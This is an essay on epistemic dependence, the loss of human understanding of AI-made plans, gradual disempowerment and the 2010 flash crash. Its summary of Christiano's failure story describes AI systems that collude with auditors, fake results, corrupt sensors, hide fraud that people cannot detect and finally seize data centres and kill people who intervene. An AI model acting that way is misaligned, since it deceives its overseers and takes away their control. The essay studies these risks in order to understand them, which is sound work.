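# Losing the ability to understand AI-made plans: epistemic dependence and human oversight

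## What it means to depend on reasoning you cannot check

Epistemic dependence means believing something, or approving a plan, by relying on reasons that another person or a machine has and the believer lacks. Patients depend on their doctors in this way, and ministers on their economists. The idea matters now because AI systems write software, prove theorems and recommend decisions, often faster than the people responsible can follow. Councils could keep voting and review boards could keep signing even after their members lose the ability to say why a plan should work or what it will do. A "plan" here is any set of decisions, proposed or already running, that a person or a machine has put together to achieve something, such as a budget, a trading strategy or a drainage scheme. The overseer is the person or body that must approve, correct or stop it.

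### Why it can be rational to believe an expert

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, began with a list of things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of the carburettor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. So either most of what he believed was irrational, or a person can have good reasons to believe a claim without having the evidence for it.

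Hardwig took the second view. If A has evidence for a claim and B has none, B may still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons for it. For instance, B may know that A has done the kind of inquiry the claim requires. Hardwig thought these reasons were odd because they concern A and add nothing to the case for the claim itself. If B trusts C, who trusts A, the chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence.

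Besides not having done the inquiry, B may lack the training to do it, or the talent to acquire that training. B may also be unable to judge A's evidence, or even to understand it. Hardwig held that B's belief can still be rational, mainly because the alternative is so unattractive. Someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than someone who deferred. And if deference were irrational, people would become less rational as their culture learned more.

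Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects the thesis that the layperson has no evidence, but agrees with Hardwig that experts depend heavily on one another. The dispute is partly about the word "evidence", as Hardwig expected. It makes little difference to someone approving a plan, because on either view the layperson's reasons are only as good as the expert's.

Four things can make such trust reasonable. The first is a track record. If a source has regularly done better than you on questions of this kind, you will be right more often by taking its answer than by working out your own. The second is rival experts. Hardwig's example is asking other physicians about the local cardiologists, though he adds that this only extends the dependence, since you now rely on the other physicians. The third is accountability. A layperson may rationally refuse to defer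 to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig noticed that such charges matter more coming from laypeople than among peers, because peers can test the argument itself and will discover the deception. The fourth, on which the others depend, is reasons that somebody else can examine. Rivals can rank an expert only if they can follow the expert's work, and colleagues expose fraud by checking it.

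Experts need these supports as much as laypeople do. Hardwig reproduced the first page of a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then measured 300,000 interesting events to find 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper came about. Hardwig suggested that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the team as a whole knows it.

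### When no person holds the reasons

The physicists' knowledge was scattered, but it was held mostly by people, and a patient doubter could have gone from one to the next. Computer simulation changes that. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether the result deserves belief. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. (Humphreys used one term for both in 2004 but later found the distinction useful.) In his view, most simulations are essentially opaque because the computer performs too many steps, too quickly and with too many interactions between them, for any person or team to follow or retrace in practice.

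Both definitions are relative to a person, and the weaker one is also relative to a time, so something opaque can later become clear. A step in a proof that baffles a student is trivial to the lecturer. Humphreys notes that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that only a computer can handle today, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. Opacity alone also doesn't determine whether to believe a result. Philosophers have long argued over whether people must know how an instrument works to trust its readings, and many people read a thermometer correctly without knowing how it works.

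Opacity does change how Hardwig's chain ends. People wrote the simulation's equations and code, but nobody has followed its run step by step. People are further removed from the workings of a modern AI model, because its engineers write the procedure that trains it but not the rules it ends up with.

### Which supports carry over to AI

In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), Benjamin Lange asks when people should defer to an AI system over human experts and over their own judgment. He accepts that some systems could be epistemic authorities, meaning sources in a much better position than the user to judge some subject. But he rejects the view, held by defenders of the track-record argument, that users should then discard their own reasons and adopt the system's output.

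Of the usual reasons for trusting human experts, a track record applies best to AI. A hospital can test an image-reading system on thousands of scans whose diagnoses it already knows, and Lange says that narrow medical-imaging systems come close to deserving deference after rigorous clinical validation. But a track record is evidence only about tasks like the ones in it, and many of the most important plans are one-offs or take decades to show results.

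Anyone can put the same question to a second AI system, but agreement between the two may be weak evidence that the answer is right, since models that learned from much the same text may well make the same mistake. The user also has to think of asking a second system. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a search engine gives its user a set of documents to compare, whereas a language model returns one fluent answer in which the differences between sources are no longer visible. Their larger thesis, that such models only continue patterns of text and form no model of the world, is contested, but the observation about the user's situation does not depend on it.

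Accountability is the safeguard that carries over least well from human experts to AI systems. A structural engineer can lose her licence for signing a bad drawing, but an AI system can't be penalised this way. The blame falls on the company that built it or the official who approved its work, neither of whom may have been able to follow the reasoning. The company that trains and sells the system also has its own interests, so the layperson's question about who profits applies to it. Lange therefore seems too generous in crediting AI systems with operating without the social and economic pressures that distort human experts' judgement.

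Lange argues that even a human expert who explains little shares a framework with colleagues, who can partly reconstruct the expert's reasoning. Many AI systems have no such reasoning for people to reconstruct. They also lack the signs that people use to notice when an expert is struggling, such as hesitation and self-doubt. Models that write out their steps before answering weaken this objection, although the written steps may differ from the process that produced the answer.

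Lange proposes deferring by default to a system with a proven advantage, except in four circumstances: the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system; the system shows signs of bias or recurring error; a comparably reliable human or AI source disagrees; or the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not take into account. He concludes that few current systems will easily qualify for deference. The rule is sensible, but it works only if the user can recognise these circumstances. Someone who cannot follow a plan will struggle to say what it leaves out, so the rule protects users less as plans get harder to follow. Lange answers that experts will stay in practice if they keep weighing the system's output against their own reasons. It is an empirical question whether they will keep doing this when the system is nearly always right.

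### Three things a person may fail to understand

People who complain that nobody understands an AI system conflate its internal workings, the reasons for a plan it has produced, and the effects that plan will have on the world.

A person can know how a program works and still not know the reason for a particular decision. *What computers shouldn't do*, a lecture slide from the University of St Andrews, gives the example of a move by Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Conversely, a doctor who knows nothing about neural networks can follow the case for a treatment that a model recommends, much as a patient can follow the doctor's reasons without knowing any neuroscience.

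Understanding a plan's effects is separate from understanding the reasons for it or the internal workings of the AI that made it. Residents of a town may follow every argument for a new bypass and still be surprised by the traffic, which depends on what thousands of drivers do once the road is open. An overseer most directly needs to understand the reasons and the effects. The internal workings matter mainly for checking whether the stated reasons are the ones that shaped the plan.

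### Four grounds for accepting a plan

Suppose a coastal city asks an AI system to design its flood defence, and the city council has to vote on the plan. The system proposes a movable barrier across the river mouth, a rule for when to close it, a meadow upstream that floods when the river is high, and walls lower than the city's engineers expected.

It could ask its engineers to *understand* the plan, which means knowing why it should work and being able to say what would happen if its circumstances or parts changed. They might say that the walls can be low because the meadow takes the peak of the flood, but that if the river and the tide peak on the same night, the meadow will fill in six hours and the walls will be too low. This kind of understanding doesn't catch a false fact that a sound argument relies on. If the survey shows the meadow half a metre lower than it is, the meadow will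 hold less water than everyone supposes, and the engineers will reason correctly to the wrong answer. Understanding can also miss a cover story, in which the report gives good reasons that played no part in producing the design.

*Verification* means checking that the plan meets a stated standard, which can be done without understanding the plan. A laboratory runs the design through a hydraulic model and confirms that no water comes over the walls in a flood with a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year. Nobody at the laboratory needs to know why the walls are low. But the check covers only what is in the standard. If the standard doesn't mention the town across the estuary, a design that keeps the city dry by sending the water into that town will pass.

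The council might instead build the barrier and *judge by results*, accepting the plan because measured outcomes look good. But even a barrier that is useless against the 1 per cent flood would probably go ten years without facing one. The chance that no such flood arrives in that time is 0.99 to the power of ten, or about 90 per cent, and over thirty years it is still 74 per cent. Results can also mislead when the city measures the wrong thing, such as counting flooded streets inside its boundary while the saltmarsh outside it dies.

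The council could also *trust the source*, because the company's system has designed defences for forty other cities and none of them has flooded. This is pure epistemic dependence, and it misses whatever is different this time, such as softer ground or a new version of the model under the old name. The council can also miss that everyone is trusting someone else. It may rely on the ministry, the ministry on the insurer and the insurer on the company, without anyone having examined the drawings.

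Real councils mix these grounds, and they should, because each is prone to different errors. But if the mix doesn't include understanding, the council can miss that a test is out of date. As rainfall patterns shift, the design will keep passing a test written for the old climate, and recognizing this takes somebody who knows why the walls are low.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, cite studies in which people who rely too heavily on automated recommendations become worse at detecting errors and stepping in. An engineer with this bias might miss a weak joint in the machine's drawing that she would have caught in a colleague's, so having a qualified reviewer does not guarantee the council a real review. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let people supervise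 AI systems on tasks that people could not do or check unaided. For example, the city might use a second AI system to look for faults in the barrier design and present each one in a form the city's engineers can test.

### Wiener and Weizenbaum

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, raised this worry long before today's AI systems existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) challenged the assumption that people can always interfere with a machine because people made it. He allowed that humans may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But a fast machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and then human criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

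Wiener pointed to a checkers program that learned from the record of its own games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the man who had programmed it. He argued that such techniques leave the designer and operator without an effective understanding of many of the stages by which the machine reaches its conclusions. An off switch is then not enough, because the operator may not know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand up because he cannot feel where his limbs are. He also imagined a bottle factory run by a program for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

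Wiener's evidence, a checkers program and some parables, is thin for so large a claim. His remedy was that human understanding should develop in step with the machine's performance, but he gave no method for achieving this. Still, his argument requires only that the process stay opaque for longer than the plan takes to do its damage, which is a weaker condition than Humphreys's essential opacity.

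Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, worried more about entrenchment than speed. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) has a chapter on programs that nobody understands any more, and he wrote of systems that had become indispensable to users who no longer understood them. According to the University of St Andrews summary of his view, one of his main reasons for keeping computers out of decisions such as legal cases and battlefield planning was that large AI programs are incomprehensible. In a passage that Nicholas Carr quoted on Edge, Weizenbaum explained that computers become indispensable because, once one is enmeshed in enough vital parts of a structure, nobody can remove it without fatally damaging the whole.

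One reply is that a program becomes less dangerous if it can explain its reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions, and if the manager using it remains able and willing to overrule it. The entrenchment Weizenbaum described could undermine the second condition. A manager who learns in time that a program is going wrong may still leave it running, because payroll and hospital bed assignments now depend on it and stopping it would do more harm that week than letting it continue.

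## Christiano's scenario of an economy that people can judge only by its results

Wiener's bottle-factory owner went bankrupt because he learned too late what his program was doing. In his short story *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagined something similar happening to a whole economy, even though people watch it closely throughout. They lose their understanding of machine-made plans one reasonable step at a time. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people want, and "outer" refers to the objective that developers train a system on. The systems in the story pursue something close to the objective people gave them, but that objective is flawed.

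### A boom that people stop being able to follow

At the start of Christiano's scenario, machine-learning systems run factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. Other systems design the factories, write code and invest money based on complicated forecasts and machine-made audits. Investors can't tell whether they are in a bubble, but they can see huge solar farms going up and they want a share. Defence contractors use AI to design drones, and everyone expects that AI will also have to command them, because the battles would be too fast for any person to follow. Christiano writes that everything up to this point more or less makes sense to people.

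Then engineers find that they can't tell what the robots in a new factory are doing, or whether its design gives up too much robustness to save money. The case for an investment depends on where the economy will be in six months and includes predictions about electricity prices that nobody can assess. Generals don't know what would happen in a war with billions of drones. This affects how developers can train the systems as well as who can approve the plans. Developers could once train a system to produce designs that looked good to human engineers, but the engineers' approval is a poor guide to their quality when they can't evaluate the designs.

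Christiano returned to this stage in a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. He said AI systems would be numerous and fast, and would have seen far more data about their own domain than any person. He added that people who put an AI system to work today often have to understand it quite well, but that the job of putting these systems to work is likely to be automated too. A firm could then stop understanding its own business simply because none of its employees needed to.

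People in the story fall back on judging by results. Amazon pays its shareholders, American cities stay safe in elaborate war games, and the numbers in people's investment accounts go up. Sometimes the apparent results are false. One investor's AI adviser puts his money into a Ponzi scheme, and he finds out only when he tries to withdraw it. A factory's system colludes with the auditors who value its output, so the quarterly report is excellent even though there is no revenue. In a war game, the drones let the enemy take a city, and they corrupt the city's communications so that everything there appears fine.

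### Why better measurement runs out

People fix these frauds fairly easily. When a fund turns out to be fraudulent, the trainers give the adviser a large penalty, however good the balance looked at first. When somebody corrects an audit, they use the corrected figures and add a penalty. The army checks on the city by satellite as well as by radio. The systems learn that this quarter's figures are only evidence of what they will be judged on, which includes whether anything looks suspicious next year.

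People then audit the auditors. Cameras and email records would reveal anyone threatening an auditor, and if someone tampers with the link to one camera, a hundred others can record the tampering. AI systems also predict what all these sensors will show, so that people can reject a plan if anything in the prediction looks odd.

The weakness of this training is that it rewards a system when no trouble ever appears in the record, whether nothing went wrong or something did and no report of it reached a person. This hardly matters while people understand the world that the sensors monitor, because hiding trouble is usually harder than avoiding it and a failed cover-up brings a penalty. Each added sensor makes a cover-up harder still. But the penalty gives a system no reason to avoid fraud that people will never discover.

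Nor can people keep adding better sensors forever. They can ask an AI system to design one, but then they have to judge the design, and they can only do so with measurements they already have. They can check whether a new camera agrees with the old cameras and whether it catches the frauds they have thought to stage. A camera could pass both tests and still miss a kind of trouble that no existing instrument registers. To do better, somebody has to anticipate a new way for things to go wrong and recognise that the present sensors would miss it. Christiano says this work was always slow, and by the end of the story it is hopelessly slow compared with the automated world. (Researchers have also posed tampering with measurements as a formal problem, in a thought experiment about a vault.)

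### When nobody can tell a warning from a false alarm

Meanwhile the factories mostly make parts for other factories. Chief executives mainly decide how to delegate to AI, and they sound well informed because AI assistants supply their talking points. At one stage drones become able to steal, kidnap and extort without being traced to an owner. Governments respond with more cameras and elaborate record-keeping, so that somebody is always liable for an attack. People know the rules work because they are safe, but they don't understand how the rules or the surveillance work. They don't understand the treaties between states either, and trust them because nobody is dying.

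For a time, AI watchdogs can explain why some small irregularity is the start of real trouble, and people act on what they learn. Later the explanations become too hard to check. Watchdogs trained to find alarming stories will always find some, so people grow numb to the stories. When people investigate a claimed problem, some AI auditors tell them that nothing is wrong. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way anyone would understand. Inspectors who take a factory apart find huge numbers of robots and components whose purpose they can't identify.

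Alarms are useful only if people can check enough of them to learn which to believe. Adding a second watchdog doesn't help people who can't assess either watchdog's reasons.

By now people have avoided any disaster that would show up on camera, because the forecasts let them see it coming and choose another plan. That leaves the disasters that the cameras would miss. In the last stage of the story, machines insert vulnerabilities into the sensors, destroy some of them and seize the data centres. They replace the training data with images of perfect news forever, and they stop or kill the people who try to intervene. Taking over every sensor at once, and permanently, removes the chance that someone would find out later, which had kept the systems honest.

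### Why people carry on while they can still stop

For much of the story, people could shut the new economy down. They still understand it well enough to scrap the factories, or to leave them idle while experts work out what they do. The main obstacle is that any country that did this alone would become militarily irrelevant. The American defence establishment believes that falling even a few years behind China could be fatal, and its AI systems produce good forecasts of what would happen if only the United States stopped. Governments adopt safety rules, but they strongly prefer rules that don't make them less competitive.

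People also have beautiful new homes and excellent products, and they are healthier and better educated than before. Someone who wanted to stop would have to ask them to give up these benefits because of a harm that no instrument detects.

The military part of this reasoning also appears in nonfiction. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that refusing to adopt a superior AI system may look irresponsible to national security leaders. Yet as such systems take over more military functions, operations become too opaque and complex for people to oversee meaningfully.

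The competitive argument seems stronger for companies than for armies. A company finds out every day whether customers buy its products, so if it performs better with an AI system in charge, it will take business from its rivals. An army may go decades without a major war. Its generals would have to rely on war games, and in Christiano's own story the drones fake one. Two countries could therefore race to deploy weapons that neither can evaluate, without good evidence that the weapons would help. Fear of falling behind may be enough to keep them racing, but a general who pointed out the lack of evidence would have a good case for slowing down.

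### How seriously Christiano takes the story

Christiano calls the story informal and says its outcome is worse than he expects. He also made alignment somewhat harder than he expects and society more competent. He puts the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these three counts. If the three were independent, the chance of a future at least this extreme in all three ways would be less than 1 per cent. That figure is not an estimate of the chance that people lose track of what their measurements mean, which could happen in many milder futures.

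He also lists ways the story could change. In the main version, the systems generalise their training "correctly", meaning that they keep trying to make things look good to people judging with machine assistance. A system might instead come to care only about the data entering its own training process, and would then need to seize only its own hardware. Or it might have some unrelated goal and behave well until it had enough power to pursue it. It could then leave the sensors alone, as long as people could no longer take back what it controlled. Christiano thinks both variants would usually lead to failure earlier than in his main story. Adding sensors would help less against them, though he sees more possible technical solutions.

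Christiano guesses that 3 to 30 years would pass between a world that is "kind of weird" and one in which AI progress is completely out of human hands. The story is set near the 3-year end, which feels a bit fast to him. A much slower change would be much less frightening, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems. He also doubts that society would be as competent and unified as it is in the story. He thinks it at least as natural to imagine AI systems openly committing fraud and theft while people shout at each other and society's ways of correcting mistakes collapse. The story also leaves out the alignment research that people and AI assistants would be doing all along, which might succeed.

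In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) later that year, Christiano guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation. This figure averages over worlds where people succeed and worlds where they fail. If he knew that alignment would fail as badly as possible, he would expect a loss close to 100 per cent.

### Institutions that no longer need people

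In Christiano's story, machines finally take control by force. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their institutions even if no AI system used force or sought power. They start from the premise that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people.

People influence institutions explicitly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The rest of their influence is a by-product of being useful. Consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of US GDP, and payments for labour have stayed at around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. A person can buy a coffee because they have earned money and because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living. If AI did the work, people could no longer express their preferences in the market by spending their wages.

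States similarly depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives off AI profits to one that lives off oil, which can be less responsive to its citizens. In culture, harmful ideologies have always had a limit, because a group that destroys its own members eventually has nobody left to spread its ideas. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas would remove that limit.

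The paper argues that these institutions may not keep each other in check, because influence can travel in either direction. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, and a state that supports unemployed citizens with an income from AI profits gains economic power over them. This support solves the economic problem by making everyone depend on the state's goodwill when the state needs them least.

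Replacing people with AI also removes much of what society knows about itself. A benefits officer can refuse an unlawful instruction, which gives citizens some leverage, and she also knows which families a new rule will hurt. The paper describes politicians who still pass the laws but ask AI systems what to pass, how to write it and what the existing law is. Reviewing an AI decision may require more AI. People might also stop learning a job long before a machine can do it, because neither they nor their employers want to pay for skills that will soon be worthless.

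The proposed remedies include tracking the share of major company decisions that AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and requiring AI output to be understandable to people. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value is lost by following a rule, the more companies gain by evading it and countries gain by not adopting it. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

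### Who would lose power

The economist Tyler Cowen, unconvinced, asks in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) why the future should not be decentralised, with many people owning AI systems and plenty of checks and balances. He points out that one person already has almost no bargaining power if the rest of society unites against them, but that societies rarely unite in that way. He sees no reason to think that AI systems in China and America would collude against humans. This is a good argument against a machine conspiracy, but the paper doesn't describe one. In the paper, companies replace people because they compete with one another, so more competitors might speed up the process.

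A more detailed critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2025. It argues that if AI takes all the jobs, the income goes to whoever owns the capital, and by default those owners are people. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition among copies might push the wages down to subsistence level, or governments could tax them at more than 50 per cent. People with money would still decide which cultural products sell. The post considers it more likely that a few people end up with nearly all the power. Its guess is that if researchers solved alignment in the technical sense, a future in which every human loses power would be about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

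David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied with a historical example in an interview with Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet it mostly missed out on a large new source of wealth. The aristocrats lost out to other people, so the example shows only that owning the old assets may not be enough. But ownership also protects people less when they can't understand what they own. In Christiano's story, people remain the formal owners for a long time, but most of them have no idea what they are invested in or why. And if a small elite does keep control, everyone else will still live under plans they can't understand or influence.

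### Has anyone ever understood the economy?

Cowen also asked when humans were ever in control, and one can ask the same about understanding. No one knows how all the parts of a modern economy fit together, and Christiano himself remarks that most people had grown numb to this by 2020. Even economists struggle. According to New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026), Cowen laments in his new monograph that intuition no longer seems to work in economics.

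People have managed without understanding the whole economy, as the objection says, but some people have understood each part. Nobody understands the entire coffee trade, but an importer can explain the price of a shipment and an agronomist can explain a bad harvest. A journalist who suspects fraud can question them in turn, as Hardwig's patient doubter could question the physicists. In the late stage of Christiano's scenario, she would find machines in all these roles, and the only explanations would come from other machines that people had trained to keep the record free of problems.

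Some parts of today's economy are already closer to the one Christiano describes, such as the automated market whose crash in May 2010 took investigators months to explain. The difference is partly one of degree, so a society could move a long way towards Christiano's economy without passing an obvious threshold. People who say we never understood the economy may therefore be describing an early stage of the problem.

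### Tutors and advisers

AI could also make people much better at understanding the world. Christiano's scenario gives people very powerful AI tutors that explain what is happening, but people still learn far more slowly than the world changes.

People may not need to keep up with everything. A council voting on a flood barrier needs to know why the walls are low and what would make them fail, and a good tutor might explain that in an afternoon even if the full design ran to a million pages. In Christiano's story, which is set near the fast end of his range, he supposes that tutors fail even at this more modest task, but he gives no argument that they would.

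The bigger difficulty is knowing whether the tutor's account is true. If developers reward a tutor when its pupils feel they understand, it may learn to produce that feeling, much as the factory learned to produce a good quarterly report. The chief executives with their talking points can talk fluently about companies they don't understand. To find out whether a tutor has helped, somebody has to ask its pupils to predict something it didn't tell them, then compare their predictions with what happens. This is feasible for a robot arm or a sales forecast, but much harder for a plan whose effects will take twenty years to appear.

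### Trusting an AI system as people trust a doctor

People may not need to understand plans made by well-aligned AI systems. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that refusing to hand decisions to such systems could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) proposes that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on disempowerment in real conversations with language models, holds that deferring to a model is not in itself a problem, and that whether it disempowers someone depends on its effects, such as distorting the person's view of reality.

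These are good reasons to accept some epistemic dependence, and the first two would justify a great deal of it if people knew that the systems were aligned. But the usual evidence, a good track record, can't show that they are. In Christiano's story, a system whose only goal is clean reports would produce them for years, just as a system that really protects people would, until it could control the reports permanently.

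People would need some evidence about the system itself, such as what it is trying to do. In a June 2026 editorial in *Science*, quoted in *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (2026), Eric Horvitz and Robert West warn that without sustained efforts to keep AI intelligible, people may come to depend on "systems that we can neither adequately understand nor effectively guide". They are mainly concerned with understanding AI systems, rather than the plans those systems produce. Understanding a system would help an overseer tell an honest adviser from a dishonest one, but it would not show her whether the honest adviser had overlooked the town across the estuary.

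Kulveit and colleagues raise a further doubt, that each company's AI might do exactly what the company wants while the companies together produce an economy that has little use for people. The critics reply that truthful AI advisers would warn everyone in time. But *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also sketches its best case for the other side, in which people don't want to hear the warning. Most of them choose AI systems that play down the danger, and they treat those who use more truthful systems as attacking their status. This is speculative, but easy to imagine given how people choose newspapers.

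### Slower competition and the ability to reverse course

The last hope is that competition will be gentler than these accounts assume. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that only a few states and companies lead in AI, that governments can regulate companies, and that rivals who meet repeatedly can often keep cooperating. The stages may also be more gradual. *Who's in Charge?* predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete directly against autonomous AI agents, so some people would stay close to the work for longer.

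In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects more broadly that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and that the society they imagine slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Real societies argue and organise. People also respond to what they expect, as when customers who fear a bank failure cause one by withdrawing their money. Fear of AI could therefore change events before the technology does, and society's path could branch or reverse.

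This is a fair criticism of any claim that the slide is inevitable, but it doesn't show that opposition would restore understanding. People in Christiano's story resist the lawless drones and win, but the result is another layer of surveillance that nobody can follow. Opposition helps with this problem only if it aims at keeping plans understandable, and a public that mainly wants safety or jobs may accept an opaque system that provides them.

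Regulation and treaties also become harder to enforce as understanding declines. If the United States and China agreed to stop building automated weapons, each would need to know what the other's factories were making. Late in Christiano's story, people have to ask another AI system whether a factory makes widgets or weapons. This counts against the suggestion, also in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, that people can wait and deal with the problems as they emerge. People would learn more about the danger by waiting, but they may lose the inspectors and engineers they would need to act on that knowledge.

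Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating decisions to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people, because they may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Checking which of these remain helps show how much control people have lost, since they don't have to disappear together. A city council could keep the legal right to dismiss its AI planner long after the last engineer who could do the job had retired. To test whether it could manage without the planner, the council could have its own staff run the flood barrier for a month each year and redesign one section without the planner's help. If they couldn't do it, the council would know that its right to dismiss the planner was of little use, and it would still have time to train some engineers.

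## The flash crash of May 2010: a market that took months to explain

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 or 6 per cent in less than five minutes. They recovered most of the loss within the next 15 minutes, and no news could account for either movement. Staff at two US regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation, and economists have disputed parts of it since.

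The trading programs in the official account followed simple rules, the most important of which fits in a sentence. The crash shows that people can lose track of a process when many simple programs react to one another within fractions of a second, even if each firm understands its own program. Because the programs were so simple, the crash can't show what happens when machines reason better than people.

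### The afternoon of 6 May

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the joint account of the crash by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. It begins in Chicago with E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 US stocks. Each contract was worth a little over $50,000, and investors used them to bet on the whole stock market or to insure themselves against a fall.

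Prices had been dropping all day, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it already owned. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) identifies the company as Waddell & Reed. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

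The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and avoid holding much at any time. Other traders bought E-minis while selling the matching shares, which spread the selling from Chicago to the stock market. The high-frequency traders began passing contracts back and forth among themselves, which the regulators' staff compared to hot potato.

From about 2:41 the price dropped steeply. By 2:45:28 the fund's program had sold some 35,000 contracts, and the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, had lost roughly 1,000 points since the morning. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in E-minis for five seconds. After trading resumed, the price steadied and began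 to rise.

Many individual shares did worse after the pause than before it. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders made more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 prices. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

### How more volume leads to more selling

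A rule that ties sales to volume is usually sensible, because a busy market normally has plenty of buyers and a large seller can sell more without pushing the price down. But volume measures how often contracts change hands, which can rise even when hardly anyone wants to keep them.

Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute among themselves. The fund's program sells 9 per cent of the previous minute's total, so it starts with 900. If fast traders resell these contracts until each has changed hands five times, counting the fund's own sale, the 900 contracts add 4,500 to the volume and bring the total to 14,500. In the next minute the program sells 1,305. The table compares this with a market in which each contract changes hands twelve times.

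| Minute | Fund's sales if each contract changes hands 5 times | Fund's sales if each contract changes hands 12 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 1,305 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 1,487 | 2,922 |
| 4 | 1,569 | 4,056 |
| 5 | 1,606 | 5,280 |

With five trades per contract, the fund's sales level off at about 1,640 a minute. With twelve, they keep growing until the program runs out of contracts or the market runs out of buyers. If each contract changes hands *k* times, this minute's volume is 10,000 plus 0.09 × *k* times last minute's volume. It grows without limit once 0.09 × *k* exceeds 1, or when *k* is above 11.1. A person could not predict this growth by reading the fund's program alone, because *k* depends on other firms' programs.

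The real program sold an average of about 2,700 contracts a minute between 2:32 and 2:45. If it kept to its 9 per cent target, the whole market was trading about 30,000 a minute. These figures don't show how much of that volume came from the fund's own contracts being resold, so it is uncertain how strong the feedback loop was that day. The falling price didn't slow the program, because price wasn't part of its rule.

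### Why the explanation took almost five months

Twelve days after the crash, the two regulators released a preliminary report that drew attention to one large seller. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports that about 250 firms traded E-minis between 2:00 and 3:00, and that this one did nothing but sell from 2:32 to 2:51.

The stock market was much harder to reconstruct. More than 19 billion shares had changed hands that day on many exchanges and private trading venues. Mary Schapiro, who then chaired the SEC, said later in May that no standardised, automated system collected data across all of them. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2010) describes the separate systems that existed. Regulators used a decades-old system to request trading records from brokers, and the brokers' regulatory body had kept a separate record of orders since 1996. The New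 York Stock Exchange had added another in 1999, and several options exchanges had built theirs from 2000. Thomases recounts in *A Step in the Right Direction* that dozens of regulators had to fit these records together, and found data that didn't match and was sometimes wrong. Schapiro told The Fiscal Times that it was "not acceptable" for the regulator of the world's largest capital markets to have such trouble.

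Missing data can't be the whole explanation, however, because the records for E-minis were excellent. Every E-mini trade takes place on one exchange, so the CFTC has a record of the accounts on both sides. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, *Journal of Finance*, 2017) used these records to compare 6 May with the three days before it. The regulators had used an early version of the analysis in their own report.

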